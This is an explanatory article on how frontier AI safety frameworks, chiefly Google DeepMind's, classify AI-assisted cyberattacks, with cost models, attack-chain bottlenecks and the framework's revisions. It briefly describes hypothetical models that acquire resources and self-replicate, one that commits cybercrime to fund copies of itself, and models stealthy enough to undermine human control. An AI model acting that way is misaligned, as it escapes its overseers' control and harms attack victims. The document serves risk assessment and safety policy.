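# Cyber enablement and cyber autonomy: how frontier AI safety frameworks classify AI-assisted cyberattacks

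## What do "cyber enablement" and "cyber autonomy" mean?

Cyber enablement and cyber autonomy are two categories of risk from artificial intelligence. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced them on 17 May 2024 in version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which describes what the company would do as its models became able to cause severe harm. Cyber enablement is AI helping people carry out cyberattacks that were beyond their skill. Cyber autonomy is AI carrying out cyberattacks with little or no human work, which makes them cheap to repeat. "Autonomy" here refers to how much of the work the AI does and does not imply that it acts on wishes of its own.

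Google set a "Critical Capability Level" (CCL) for each category, a level of ability at which a model may pose heightened risk without added safeguards. A model reaches "Cyber autonomy level 1" when it is "capable of fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". It reaches "Cyber enablement level 1" when it is "capable of enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks". Google's example of a severe attack was one that disrupts critical national infrastructure.

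Google also gave a different reason for each level. For autonomy, it said that people with limited expertise can already attack organisations with poor security, but that automation would make those attacks much cheaper and let someone run them at scale. For enablement, it was concerned about attacks that most people cannot carry out. It argued that severe attacks on high-impact targets take expertise and effort from beginning to end, but that amateurs could get past the difficult steps with help from models that write better text and code, operate other software and know more about offensive strategy.

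Google DeepMind has revised the framework three times since then, and the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has a single "Cyber uplift level 1" in place of the two categories. The distinction is still in use, though. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) traces most of the members' cyber thresholds to the same two ideas, under the names "non-expert uplift" and "autonomous cyberattack".

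### The stages of an attack

Defenders cannot control what an attacker is able or willing to do, but according to *Common Cyber Attacks*, a paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), they can deny him an opportunity by reducing their vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is the working code or procedure that takes advantage of that flaw. Someone who knows of a vulnerability still needs an exploit before they can use it.

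Once a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it can issue a patch. Organisations that install the patch are safe from that exploit, while those that delay remain easy targets for opportunistic attackers. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists and even a careful organisation is exposed. Finding one can take months of expert research, as Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues note in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. The effort required has done much to keep amateurs away from well-defended systems, and nearly every member of the Frontier Model Forum treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker of danger.

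Breaking in is only one part of an attack. Security specialists describe the whole as an attack chain or "kill chain", meaning the stages from finding a target to causing the damage. *Common Cyber Attacks* has a plain version with four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Rodriguez and colleagues use a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target.
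2. Weaponization: he prepares the malicious code.
3. Delivery: he gets it to the target, for instance by email.
4. Exploitation: he uses a vulnerability to break in.
5. Installation: he plants software that keeps the way in open.
6. Command and control: he directs that software from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: he steals, locks or destroys whatever he came for.

An amateur who completes six of these stages but gets stuck at the seventh has usually achieved nothing. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage that presents a serious hurdle a bottleneck, and a bottleneck can occur anywhere in the chain. A model can therefore enable an attack even if it is good only at the stages its user is bad at.

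A hardened target is a system that its owners defend to a high standard by patching promptly, requiring more than a password and watching for intruders. Google's autonomy level refers to the opposite, an organisation with a limited security posture. Neither term has an agreed measure. The Frontier Model Forum found little consensus among its members even on what counts as a security "best practice", and Google did not specify in version 1.0 how poor defences must be to count as limited.

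Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with the model, compared with a stated baseline without it. If the same person could have got just as far with a search engine and a free hacking tool, the uplift is nil, even if the model's answers look alarming. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts a baseline fixed at some past date with one that moves as other tools improve. A fixed baseline is consistent but ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with the model. A moving baseline can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". Each new model adds only a little to what is already available, so no single step crosses the line, but the steps add up. Version 1.0 of Google's framework compared a model's help to amateurs in biology with "other means" of causing harm, but included no comparison in its two cyber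 levels.

### How the two categories differ

With these terms in hand, the two levels separate along three lines.

| | Cyber enablement | Cyber autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | An amateur who could not do it otherwise | Anyone, including people who already do it by hand |
| Target | High-impact systems, such as national infrastructure | Organisations with limited security |
| What AI changes | The skill an attacker needs | The cost of each attack, and so the number of attacks |

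Suppose a gang extorts small businesses. Its members know how to break into a dental practice that hasn't patched its booking software, but each break-in takes one of them an evening, so they manage perhaps ten a month. They then hand the work to a model, which finds practices with the same flaw, breaks in, locks the files and sends the ransom demand, hundreds of times a night. The attacks are no more sophisticated than before. This is cyber autonomy, because the model provides labour to a gang that already had the skill.

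Suppose a man with a grudge against his regional electricity company can follow an online tutorial but not do much more. Over several weeks, a model helps him study the company's network, find a way in, produce code he could never have written himself, and reach the systems that control the supply, and he cuts off a city's power. This is cyber enablement rather than cyber autonomy, because the model supplied the skill but the man was at the keyboard throughout.

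The middle row of the table relies partly on an inference. Google defined the enablement level by how severe the attack is and never wrote that the target must be hardened. Its remark about the expertise that severe attacks require suggests that they mostly involve well-defended systems. But if a piece of national infrastructure has poor security, an amateur might need little help to do severe harm.

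A single model can also reach both levels. If it could carry out the whole attack on the electricity company, the man would only have to ask, and the model would have enabled an amateur without teaching him anything. But neither level implies the other. A model might teach an amateur very well and still need a person to carry out every step, or it might attack thousands of dental practices on its own but fail against a well-defended network.

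Rodriguez and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. These categories don't match Google's exactly. For example, a model that halves the time a human team spends on each victim gives throughput uplift but doesn't reach cyber autonomy level 1, which requires full automation. They also list the new threats that autonomous systems could create, such as automated reconnaissance, as a separate risk.

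Google set no cyber level for help to experts, though it did for biology. Its biology levels separated help to amateurs from help to people with a doctorate or more, who might use a model to develop novel threats. A model that made an elite hacking group far more effective, without helping amateurs or automating simple attacks, would therefore have reached neither cyber level. The Frontier Model Forum observes that other developers' frameworks also seldom set thresholds for highly skilled and well-resourced attackers, even though these may be the people able to do the greatest harm.

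Google did not rank the two levels. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a blog review of version 1.0, rates enablement as the more dangerous, calling it "a five alarm fire in the wrong hands" and saying cyber autonomy would be "quite bad" without safeguards. That seems right for any single attack, since the enablement level is defined in terms of severe attacks. It is less clear for total damage, because many small attacks can also do a lot of harm, and Google did not estimate the damage from either level.

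### Frameworks and capability thresholds

These levels appeared in a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). METR, a research organisation that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September. In May 2024, days after Google launched its framework, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds.

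Most of these companies already had ordinary risk management policies. The frameworks supplement them by addressing harms that would be severe, large in scale and possibly irreversible, especially harms from abilities that no model has yet. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) stated in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the risks were beyond the models of that time. Companies wrote the thresholds down early to settle what would count as dangerous before they had a finished model and a financial interest in releasing it.

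A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a framework requires new safeguards. Thresholds could instead be based on computing power or the probability of a catastrophe. The computing power that goes into a model is easy to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. The probability of a catastrophe is closer to what people care about, but nobody can estimate it reliably. The Frontier Model Forum says capability has become the most common choice for cyber risk because it is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to assess than the probability of a catastrophe.

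Google's process begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with an AI model and how. For enablement, this might be an amateur who wants to cut off a water supply but cannot find a usable vulnerability or move through the network once inside. Google then defines the CCL as the minimal set of capabilities an AI model would need to play its part in such an attack.

Google planned "early warning evaluations" with a threshold below the CCL, so that it would have time to prepare before a model reached the CCL itself. It aimed to repeat them after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and at every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power, model size, training data and better algorithms. For this purpose, a model's abilities include any that others could foreseeably add by fine-tuning it or connecting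 it to tools.

If a model passes the evaluations, Google draws up a response plan with two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them may be able to remove every other protection. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring for misuse, limit what users can get from it. If the safeguards are not ready in time, Google would pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests, to keep the model from reaching the CCL without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum calls this structure "if-then". It lets a developer put off building protections against abilities that may be years away, but it works only if the tests detect those abilities early enough.

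Version 1.0 gave little detail on how the framework would work in practice. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, a report for the news site Semafor, found little technical detail on how the company would conduct the evaluations. The review *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* criticised Google for defining levels of safeguard without any plan connecting them to the dangerous capabilities. This was fair, as Google itself listed both that mapping and more precise risk modelling as future work. The cyber levels were also loosely worded. "Amateur", "sophisticated" and "severe" all call for judgement, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same model had reached a given level.

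### The separate "Autonomy" domain

Google used "autonomy" for two different things in version 1.0. One was cyber autonomy, and the other was a separate risk domain called "Autonomy", which had its own level. A model would reach "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Google was concerned that such a model could do harm in many ways, that a shortage of resources would not limit it, and that it might be especially difficult to contain if well-equipped criminals supported it.

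The gang's model in the example above has cyber autonomy but may have none of these abilities. It runs on computers that the gang pays for, and it stops when the gang switches it off. Another model could earn money from honest freelance work, rent servers and copy itself onto them without attacking anyone. Google defined both the general domain and the cyber domain in terms of misuse, and left AI systems that act against humans to future versions of its framework.

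One system could still be capable of both cyberoffence and autonomous replication. Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, describes in its policy a model that commits cybercrime to sustain itself and spends the proceeds on more copies of itself. METR nevertheless lists the two separately, with autonomous replication as a threat that only some developers evaluate.

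## How would AI help lead to more attacks or worse ones?

The harm that one kind of attacker does in a year depends on four numbers:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation SaferAI, uses the same four factors to estimate how much AI adds to cyber risk. "Expected" harm is an average over good and bad years. The formula only makes sense for one group of similar attackers at a time, since an average of teenagers and intelligence services would not accurately describe either group. The total for all cyberattacks is the sum over many such groups.

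Cyber autonomy mainly lets each attacker make more attempts, because each attempt costs less. Cyber enablement lets more people seriously attempt a severe attack and makes them more likely to succeed. It also increases the damage they can do, since someone who could once only deface a website might now be able to attack a power network.

### Two worked examples

All the numbers in these examples are invented, so only the proportions within each one matter.

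Autonomy can increase total harm by making each attack attempt cheaper. Suppose 1,000 attackers extort small businesses, each spending $10,000 a year on 20 attempts, or $500 per attempt. If 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000, the 20,000 attempts lead to 400 successes and $20 million of harm a year. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $50, each attacker can make 200 attempts on the same budget, and the yearly harm rises to $200 million. Automated attempts may be clumsier than manual ones, but even if the success rate halves to 1%, the harm is still $100 million. It would fall below the original $20 million only if the success rate fell below 0.2%.

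As an example of enablement, suppose 50 groups can attack national infrastructure. Each makes one attempt a year with a 10% chance of success, and each success does $500 million of damage. On average, five attacks succeed a year and do $2.5 billion of damage. Now suppose AI enables 1,000 amateurs to make one attempt each a year, with a 0.5% chance of success. They add five more successes on average, which doubles the annual damage to $5 billion.

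Each of these amateurs is twenty times less likely to succeed than a capable group, and a test of whether the model had turned a novice into an expert would come back negative, but the amateurs are dangerous because there are so many of them. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question whether developers should define uplift as the help a single attacker gets or as the combined effect on a whole population of novices.

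The autonomy example assumes that attackers' budgets stay fixed, but they might not. If attacks become more profitable, existing attackers have a reason to spend more and newcomers have a reason to join. But easy victims can run out. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a Microsoft Research paper, Herley (2014) questions whether a script that finds dozens of victims in one day would find dozens more each day after. Mass attacks are also easy to notice, so they alert defenders and rival criminals. A tenfold fall in cost could therefore produce much more or much less than ten times the harm.

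### Which attacks are worth making

A criminal who wants money needs more than the ability to break in. An attempt is worth making only if

chance of success × gain > cost

The gain is what the attacker receives, which may be far less than the damage to the victim. Herley counts everything the attacker has to do as part of the cost, including finding the victim and turning access into money.

At $500 per attempt and a 2% chance of success, the extortionists in the example need victims who will pay more than $25,000. If they attacked a dental practice that could pay only $10,000, they would get back an average of $200 per attempt and lose $300. If an attempt costs $50, they need only $2,500 from each victim who pays, and attacking the same practice makes an average profit of $150 per attempt. If the success rate then halves, they still make $50. The new victims are smaller, so the average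 damage per successful attack falls, but these attacks add to the ones that were already profitable.

This kind of calculation may explain why so many people with poor security escape harm. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out that most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, which is odd if a single weakness is enough to let an attacker in. They argue that an attacker who targets a whole population has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Many attacks therefore can't be made profitable on average, even though many individual victims would be profitable.

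If that is right, much of ordinary people's safety depends on attackers' costs, which automation would reduce. If a model could search a million people's public posts for a fraction of a cent each, attackers might find it worthwhile to look for even the dog's name.

Herley separates attacks by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, such as a mass phishing email, doubling the number of targets adds very little cost. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets, usually because someone has to research or persuade each victim. He argues that only a minority of attack types are scalable. His earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, concludes that attackers who work on victims one at a time must look for people worth more than average, and that they need this wealth to be visible and concentrated in a few hands. A model that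 researches each victim and writes each message could make such attacks much more like mass phishing by greatly reducing the cost per victim, though the total cost would still grow with the number of victims.

Cheaper attempts also make it less important to choose victims well. In one of Herley's examples, only one person in 10,000 is a viable target, meaning someone who would fall for the attack and bring in a profit. The attacker needs one attempt in 20 to work, so he must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among viable targets than among everyone else (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). If each attempt costs a tenth as much, he needs only one success in 200, and a sign that is 50 times more common is enough. He can then attack people he previously had to pass over.

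The same economics apply to the tools of an attack. Allodi and Massacci (2015) modeled a "work-averse" attacker, who has limited resources and must either write an exploit for a new vulnerability or keep using an old one. They argue that most vulnerabilities are never attacked, and they tested the model on attack records from the security company Symantec. If AI made exploits easier to write, attackers would have less reason to leave the vulnerabilities they now ignore alone.

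### Where attackers get stuck

The chance of success in the formula depends on a series of stages. If an attacker needs every stage to work, his overall chance is the product of his chances at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

Suppose an amateur has a 90% chance of completing each of six stages of an attack, but only a 1-in-10,000 chance of completing the seventh. His overall chance of success is about 0.005%. A model that made him perfect at the six easy stages would raise it only to 0.01%. A model that raised only his chance at the hard stage, to 1 in 100, would raise his overall chance a hundredfold, to about 0.5%. That is enough to make him one of the amateurs in the enablement example.

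AI helps an attacker most at the bottleneck, the stage that is holding the attacker back. Rodriguez and colleagues apply this idea to costs, arguing that the main danger of frontier AI in cyberattacks is a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to take a lot of time, money or skill. They propose tracking this much as economists track inflation, by re-estimating the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve.

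To choose the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident data from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and its security firm Mandiant. They favoured attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. This left seven types:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
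- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which abuses the way a website talks to its database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks

They identified likely bottlenecks from Mandiant's records and then checked them with a survey. Ten offensive security experts at Google assessed what it would take to repeat 13 high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. For each stage of an attack, the experts estimated how many days a Google security specialist of median skill would need without AI, and how much the specialist would have to spend on things like equipment. Each expert assessed two attacks, so seven attacks had two estimates and six had one, which a second expert reviewed.

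Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
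| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

Preparing the malicious code and studying the target together accounted for more than half of the cost. The sample is small, though, and excluding just one attack, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, lowers the share of the cost for actions on objectives from 17.6% to 11%.

These shares limit how much AI can cut the cost of an attack by automating a single stage. If a model made weaponization free, the average attack would still cost 64% of what it did before, and a fixed budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attempts. If reconnaissance were free as well, the budget would pay for a little over twice as many. To cut costs tenfold, as in the autonomy example, AI would have to take over nearly the whole chain. The 13 attacks were much more elaborate than the extortion of small businesses, whose costs may be divided quite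 differently. But in both cases, as AI makes other stages cheaper, an expensive stage that still needs a person soon becomes most of the cost.

The survey is less useful for assessing enablement because it measured where experts spend their time, which may not be where amateurs get stuck. Installation took only 3% of the experts' time, but someone who doesn't know how to do it will fail at that step. Researchers would have to watch amateurs attempt attacks to find out where they get stuck.

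Developers use bottlenecks, the steps that most obstruct attackers, to decide what to guard against as well as what to test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers identify these steps and focus on preventing their models from helping with them.

### From test scores to expected harm

Murray and colleagues want to go further and estimate every part of the formula. They argue that capability thresholds don't measure risk itself, so a developer cannot say how much a safeguard has reduced the risk or whether the safeguard is sufficient.

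They built nine scenarios, each with a particular type of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state conducting espionage. For each one, they first used case studies and data from police, government agencies and security companies to estimate the four factors in a world where AI gives attackers no meaningful help. They broke down the chance of success by step, using steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives.

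The researchers then connected these factors to what AI models can do, using two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine that attackers had a model that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. The experts then estimated how many attackers there would be, how often they would try, how likely they would be to get through each step, and how much damage they would do.

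Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and revised them. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them together, producing a spread of possible yearly losses that preserves the experts' uncertainty.

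One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different cybersecurity experts. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human experts'. Its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's.

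In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI models of 2025 than without them, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task. In the other two, expected harm fell with the 2025 models, which the researchers attribute partly to the simulated experts giving ranges that were too narrow. The main factor behind the increase was the number of attackers in some scenarios, and the chance of success or the damage in others.

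The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. This counts against the case for cyber autonomy, which relies most on that factor. The simulated experts' reasons included a greater risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure to support more attacks. But the finding is weak evidence, because it comes mostly from an AI model known to give low estimates for quantities. The two sets of tasks also measure whether a model can solve a hacking problem, which is little indication of how cheaply it could repeat an attack on thousands of organisations.

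The results are even less informative about cyber enablement as Google defined it. Murray and colleagues left out amateurs attacking critical infrastructure because they generally can't do it at present. They acknowledge that their method works poorly for attacks that don't yet happen. If the baseline is zero attackers making zero attempts, multiplying it still gives zero, so somebody has to pick the new numbers without a baseline. The figure of 1,000 amateurs in the enablement example has this problem.

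Averages may also be the wrong measure for severe attacks. Murray and colleagues note that rare catastrophes, which experts find hard to estimate, probably account for much of the expected damage. They suggest that a decision-maker might prefer to know the chance of losses above a certain amount. They advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, and they did not model how defenders would respond. For now, their method is mainly useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about.

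### Obstacles outside the attack

The bottleneck argument can also be a reason to worry less about AI. If attackers are limited by something a model doesn't supply, better hacking will have little effect. Rodriguez and colleagues would probably miss such a limit, because their survey covers what it takes to carry out an attack but not what happens to the criminal and his money afterwards.

Moving the money is the best-documented example. Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover fraud. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", often people who don't know they are part of a fraud, to receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that can't be reversed. Each mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. Stealing passwords is easy, so the number of mules limits how much money thieves can take. This helps to explain why stolen bank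 credentials have reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. If thieves used a model to steal ten times as many passwords, they would mostly gain credentials they couldn't turn into money.

This is a strong objection for bank fraud but a weaker one for ransomware. Ransomware victims can pay in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment. The criminals may still have trouble converting it into ordinary money without being traced, but by then the victim has already suffered the damage. Other attackers, like the man with a grudge against his electricity company, don't want money, so they have none to launder. Herley himself says that in non-financial attacks, the attacker has often succeeded as soon as he gets in.

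Patience is different because a model can partly make up for a lack of it. An attacker who would give up after three failed evenings may still give up with an assistant's help, because they have to read its answers and carry out the steps. If the model carries out the attack itself, they only have to leave it running. Lack of patience should therefore limit attacks that rely on enablement more than those that rely on autonomy, except where a single model provides both.

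The attacker's costs can also include the risk of arrest. Suppose each extortion attempt carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of arrest, and the attacker would pay $200,000 to avoid being caught. That adds $200 to each attempt, whether he does the work or a model does. When AI cuts the other costs from $500 to $50, the full cost falls only from $700 to $250. At a 2% success rate, he now needs victims who will pay more than $12,500, so the dental practice with $10,000 is still not worth attacking.

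How much the risk of arrest deters people depends on where they are and how likely they think arrest is. A gang in a country that won't extradite its members may see almost no risk, in which case it gets nearly the full benefit of cheaper attacks. An amateur living in the same country as his target has much more to fear, and he faces the same prison sentence even if a model gets him through every technical stage. A model might make him harder to catch, though, and Rodriguez and colleagues included avoiding attribution among the skills they tested.

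## How did Google DeepMind's two cyber categories become one?

Google merged the two categories in stages. In February 2025 it rewrote both levels so that each measured how far AI cuts the cost of an attack. That September it replaced them with a single level that measures harm. The table compares the cyber levels in all four versions of the framework and shows the security Google recommended for the weights of models that reached each level.

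| Version | What a model must be able to do | Attacker and target | Baseline | Security for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Cyber autonomy: fully automate opportunistic attacks | Anyone; organisations with limited security | None stated | None assigned |
| 1.0 | Cyber enablement: enable sophisticated and severe attacks | Amateurs; high-impact targets | None stated | None assigned |
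| 2.0 (February 2025) | Cyber autonomy: drastically cut the cost of end-to-end attacks | Anyone; organisations with limited security | None stated | Level 2 |
| 2.0 | Cyber uplift: cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Fairly well-resourced attackers; critical businesses, government bodies, national infrastructure | AI tools of 2024 | Level 2 |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Cyber uplift: help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Not specified | No generative AI | Level 2 |
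| 3.1 (April 2026) | Same as 3.0 | Not specified | No generative AI | Level 2+ |

In late July 2026, Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 of its framework as the latest. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October on the company's newest model, still uses a type of threshold that first appeared in version 3.1, so Google does not seem to have overhauled the framework since.

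### Version 2.0: both levels measure cost

In version 1.0, a model reached the autonomy level only if it could fully automate an attack. In version 2.0, Google asked whether a model could "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security, and gave full automation as one example. An end-to-end attack continues until it does damage, such as stealing critical information or disabling key systems.

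Suppose the gang that extorts dental practices has a model that needs ten minutes of a member's help per victim, when each attack used to take a whole evening. The model would not reach the version 1.0 level because a person does part of the work, but it could reach the version 2.0 level because of the time saved. Google did not specify how large a saving counts as drastic.

The other level changed more. Google replaced "enablement" with "uplift". A model now reached the level if it could significantly assist with high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost, in money or other resources, by "an order of magnitude or more" (at least tenfold) compared with using the AI technology and tools of 2024.

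Google's focus shifted from amateurs to "fairly well-resourced threat actors", who might attack critical businesses, governments and infrastructure much more often if each attack cost less. These included the elite hacking groups that neither level of version 1.0 had covered. Google also gave examples of high impact: stealing or deleting sensitive information or disrupting key systems at an organisation with strong security, and causing predictable, large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure.

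The new wording did not exclude amateurs, but a cost ratio is hard to apply to them. The man who wants to cut off his city's power could not do it alone, however long he spent, so there is no original cost from which to measure a tenfold reduction. An evaluator could use the price of hiring experts instead, but Google did not say whether that would count.

A tenfold cost reduction is also a demanding standard. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated how the costs of 13 major attacks were divided, on average, among seven stages. By those estimates, AI that made the four most expensive stages free would cut the total less than sixfold, and it would have to make five stages free to pass tenfold. The estimates assumed attackers without AI, whereas Google's baseline already included the tools of 2024. If those tools were already saving attackers money, a new model had to bring costs below a tenth of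 what they were without AI.

After these changes, both cyber levels measured the cost of attacks. In version 1.0, autonomy had been about cost and enablement about the skill attacks required. The levels in version 2.0 differed mainly in the target of the attack, so much of the merger had taken place before Google removed a level.

Google did not explain the rewording. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2.0, lists three main changes: recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for safeguards on released models, and an approach to AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. The most likely explanation for the cyber changes is that the company's researchers had begun to analyse cyber risk in terms of cost. Rodriguez and colleagues published their study of attack costs the following month.

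Google recommended security level 2 for both cyber capability levels, using a scale from the research organisation RAND for how well a developer protects its model weights. Thieves could use stolen weights to launch attacks at scale, but Google thought cybersecurity might improve as models reached these capability levels. It therefore considered the net harm from theft too uncertain to justify stronger security, which would hold back innovation more. It recommended security level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

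Level 2 is low by the standards of version 1.0, in which Google described its own five security levels and equated even the first one above ordinary industry practice with roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. But version 1.0 did not assign any of those levels to a particular capability, so version 2.0 was the first to recommend a specific security level for cyber.

In version 2.0, Google also removed the separate "Autonomy" domain, reasoning that its new section on AI systems that undermine human control covered most of the advanced risk. But it still used the word in "Machine Learning R&D autonomy", the name of a new level for models that can fully automate AI research.

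### Version 3.0: one level measures harm

Version 3.0 has a single cyber level, which a model reaches if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google dropped the autonomy level, the tenfold test, the examples of high-impact attacks and the description of the attacker.

Expected harm is the yearly average from the formula in the previous section. "Additional" means compared with a baseline without generative AI. Google gave no figure for "severe".

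The new baseline is no generative AI, so it counts more of AI's help than a baseline of 2024 tools would. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without generative AI and $500,000 with 2024 tools. A model would have to cut the cost to $50,000 for a tenfold saving over those tools, but only to $100,000 for a tenfold saving over no generative AI. Because Google compares every model with the same baseline, small improvements from one model to the next add up, which guards against the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

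But Google can still consider other companies' models later, when it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. If a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, Google's own release adds less risk. If several developers reason this way, each can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others, and the creep returns.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the post that announced version 3.0, that Google had "sharpened" its levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance and safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains more fully that Google had been looking mainly at a model's capability in isolation, and now wanted to assess more directly how much harm the model might add in the real world. In version 2.0, Google had admitted that it was unclear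 how far its levels would translate into real harm.

These reasons explain why Google began to measure harm, but not why it stopped listing autonomy separately. Google may have thought that a level based on expected harm already covered automated attacks. Or it may have decided that attacks on poorly defended organisations were not severe enough to belong in the framework. Flynn and colleagues' emphasis on the most serious threats fits the second explanation slightly better, but they did not mention the merger.

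Google DeepMind still considered cost in its assessment after removing it from the definition. For Gemini 3 Pro, it drew on expert estimates, like those of Rodriguez and colleagues, of what past high-impact attacks cost. It also estimated how much of each attack stage AI could foreseeably automate, and used the results to interpret the model's test scores. A cost saving is therefore still evidence that a model has reached the level, but version 3.0 does not specify how large the saving must be.

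### Version 3.1: stronger security, but no lower tier for cyber

In version 3.1, Google kept the wording of the cyber level and its baseline but raised the recommended security to "level 2+". This is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and against well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. Google's examples include background checks on staff with sensitive access, searches of the training data for signs of tampering, and exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers.

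Google said the change was meant to protect against insiders and non-state attackers. It made the same change for its weapons and manipulation levels, so the reason was probably not specific to cyberattacks. But its explanation of the cyber level also mentions "well-resourced state actors", who might want to steal a model that greatly helps with attacks. Google judged that security beyond the recommended level was probably not worth the harm to innovation, because automated defences and changes in society could limit the damage from a stolen model.

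The other major addition was a lower tier of "tracked capability levels", for models that may pose a risk of significant but not severe harm. In an April 2026 update to their post, Flynn and colleagues said the tier was meant to spot less extreme risks sooner. One tracked level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and another covers models that are aware enough of their situation, and stealthy enough, to undermine human control. Cyber has no tracked level. Google said it might add others as its threat modelling develops, but gave no reason for leaving cyber out.

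### Was the merger an improvement?

Measuring harm lets Google add up the effects of different kinds of attack. In the previous section's invented examples, cheaper extortion added $180 million of harm a year, and newly capable amateurs added $2.5 billion. A model that made both possible would add $2.68 billion a year. With two separate levels, a model could fall just short of both even though the combined harm was severe.

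A single level also suits attacks that don't clearly belong to either category. If the man with a grudge can tell an AI agent (a model that can operate software by itself) to attack the electricity company, an evaluator doesn't have to decide whether that is enablement or autonomy. The single level also removes the gap between version 2.0's two kinds of target. It was unclear where a hospital with average security belonged, since its defences were neither limited nor strong.

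Expected harm is also a better measure than a cost ratio. Suppose an attack costs $50 million and nobody would pay more than $1 million to carry it out. AI that cuts the cost to $5 million passes the tenfold test but causes no harm, because the attack is still not worth making. If the attack had originally cost $1.5 million, halving the cost would have made it worthwhile, even though that falls short of a tenfold cut.

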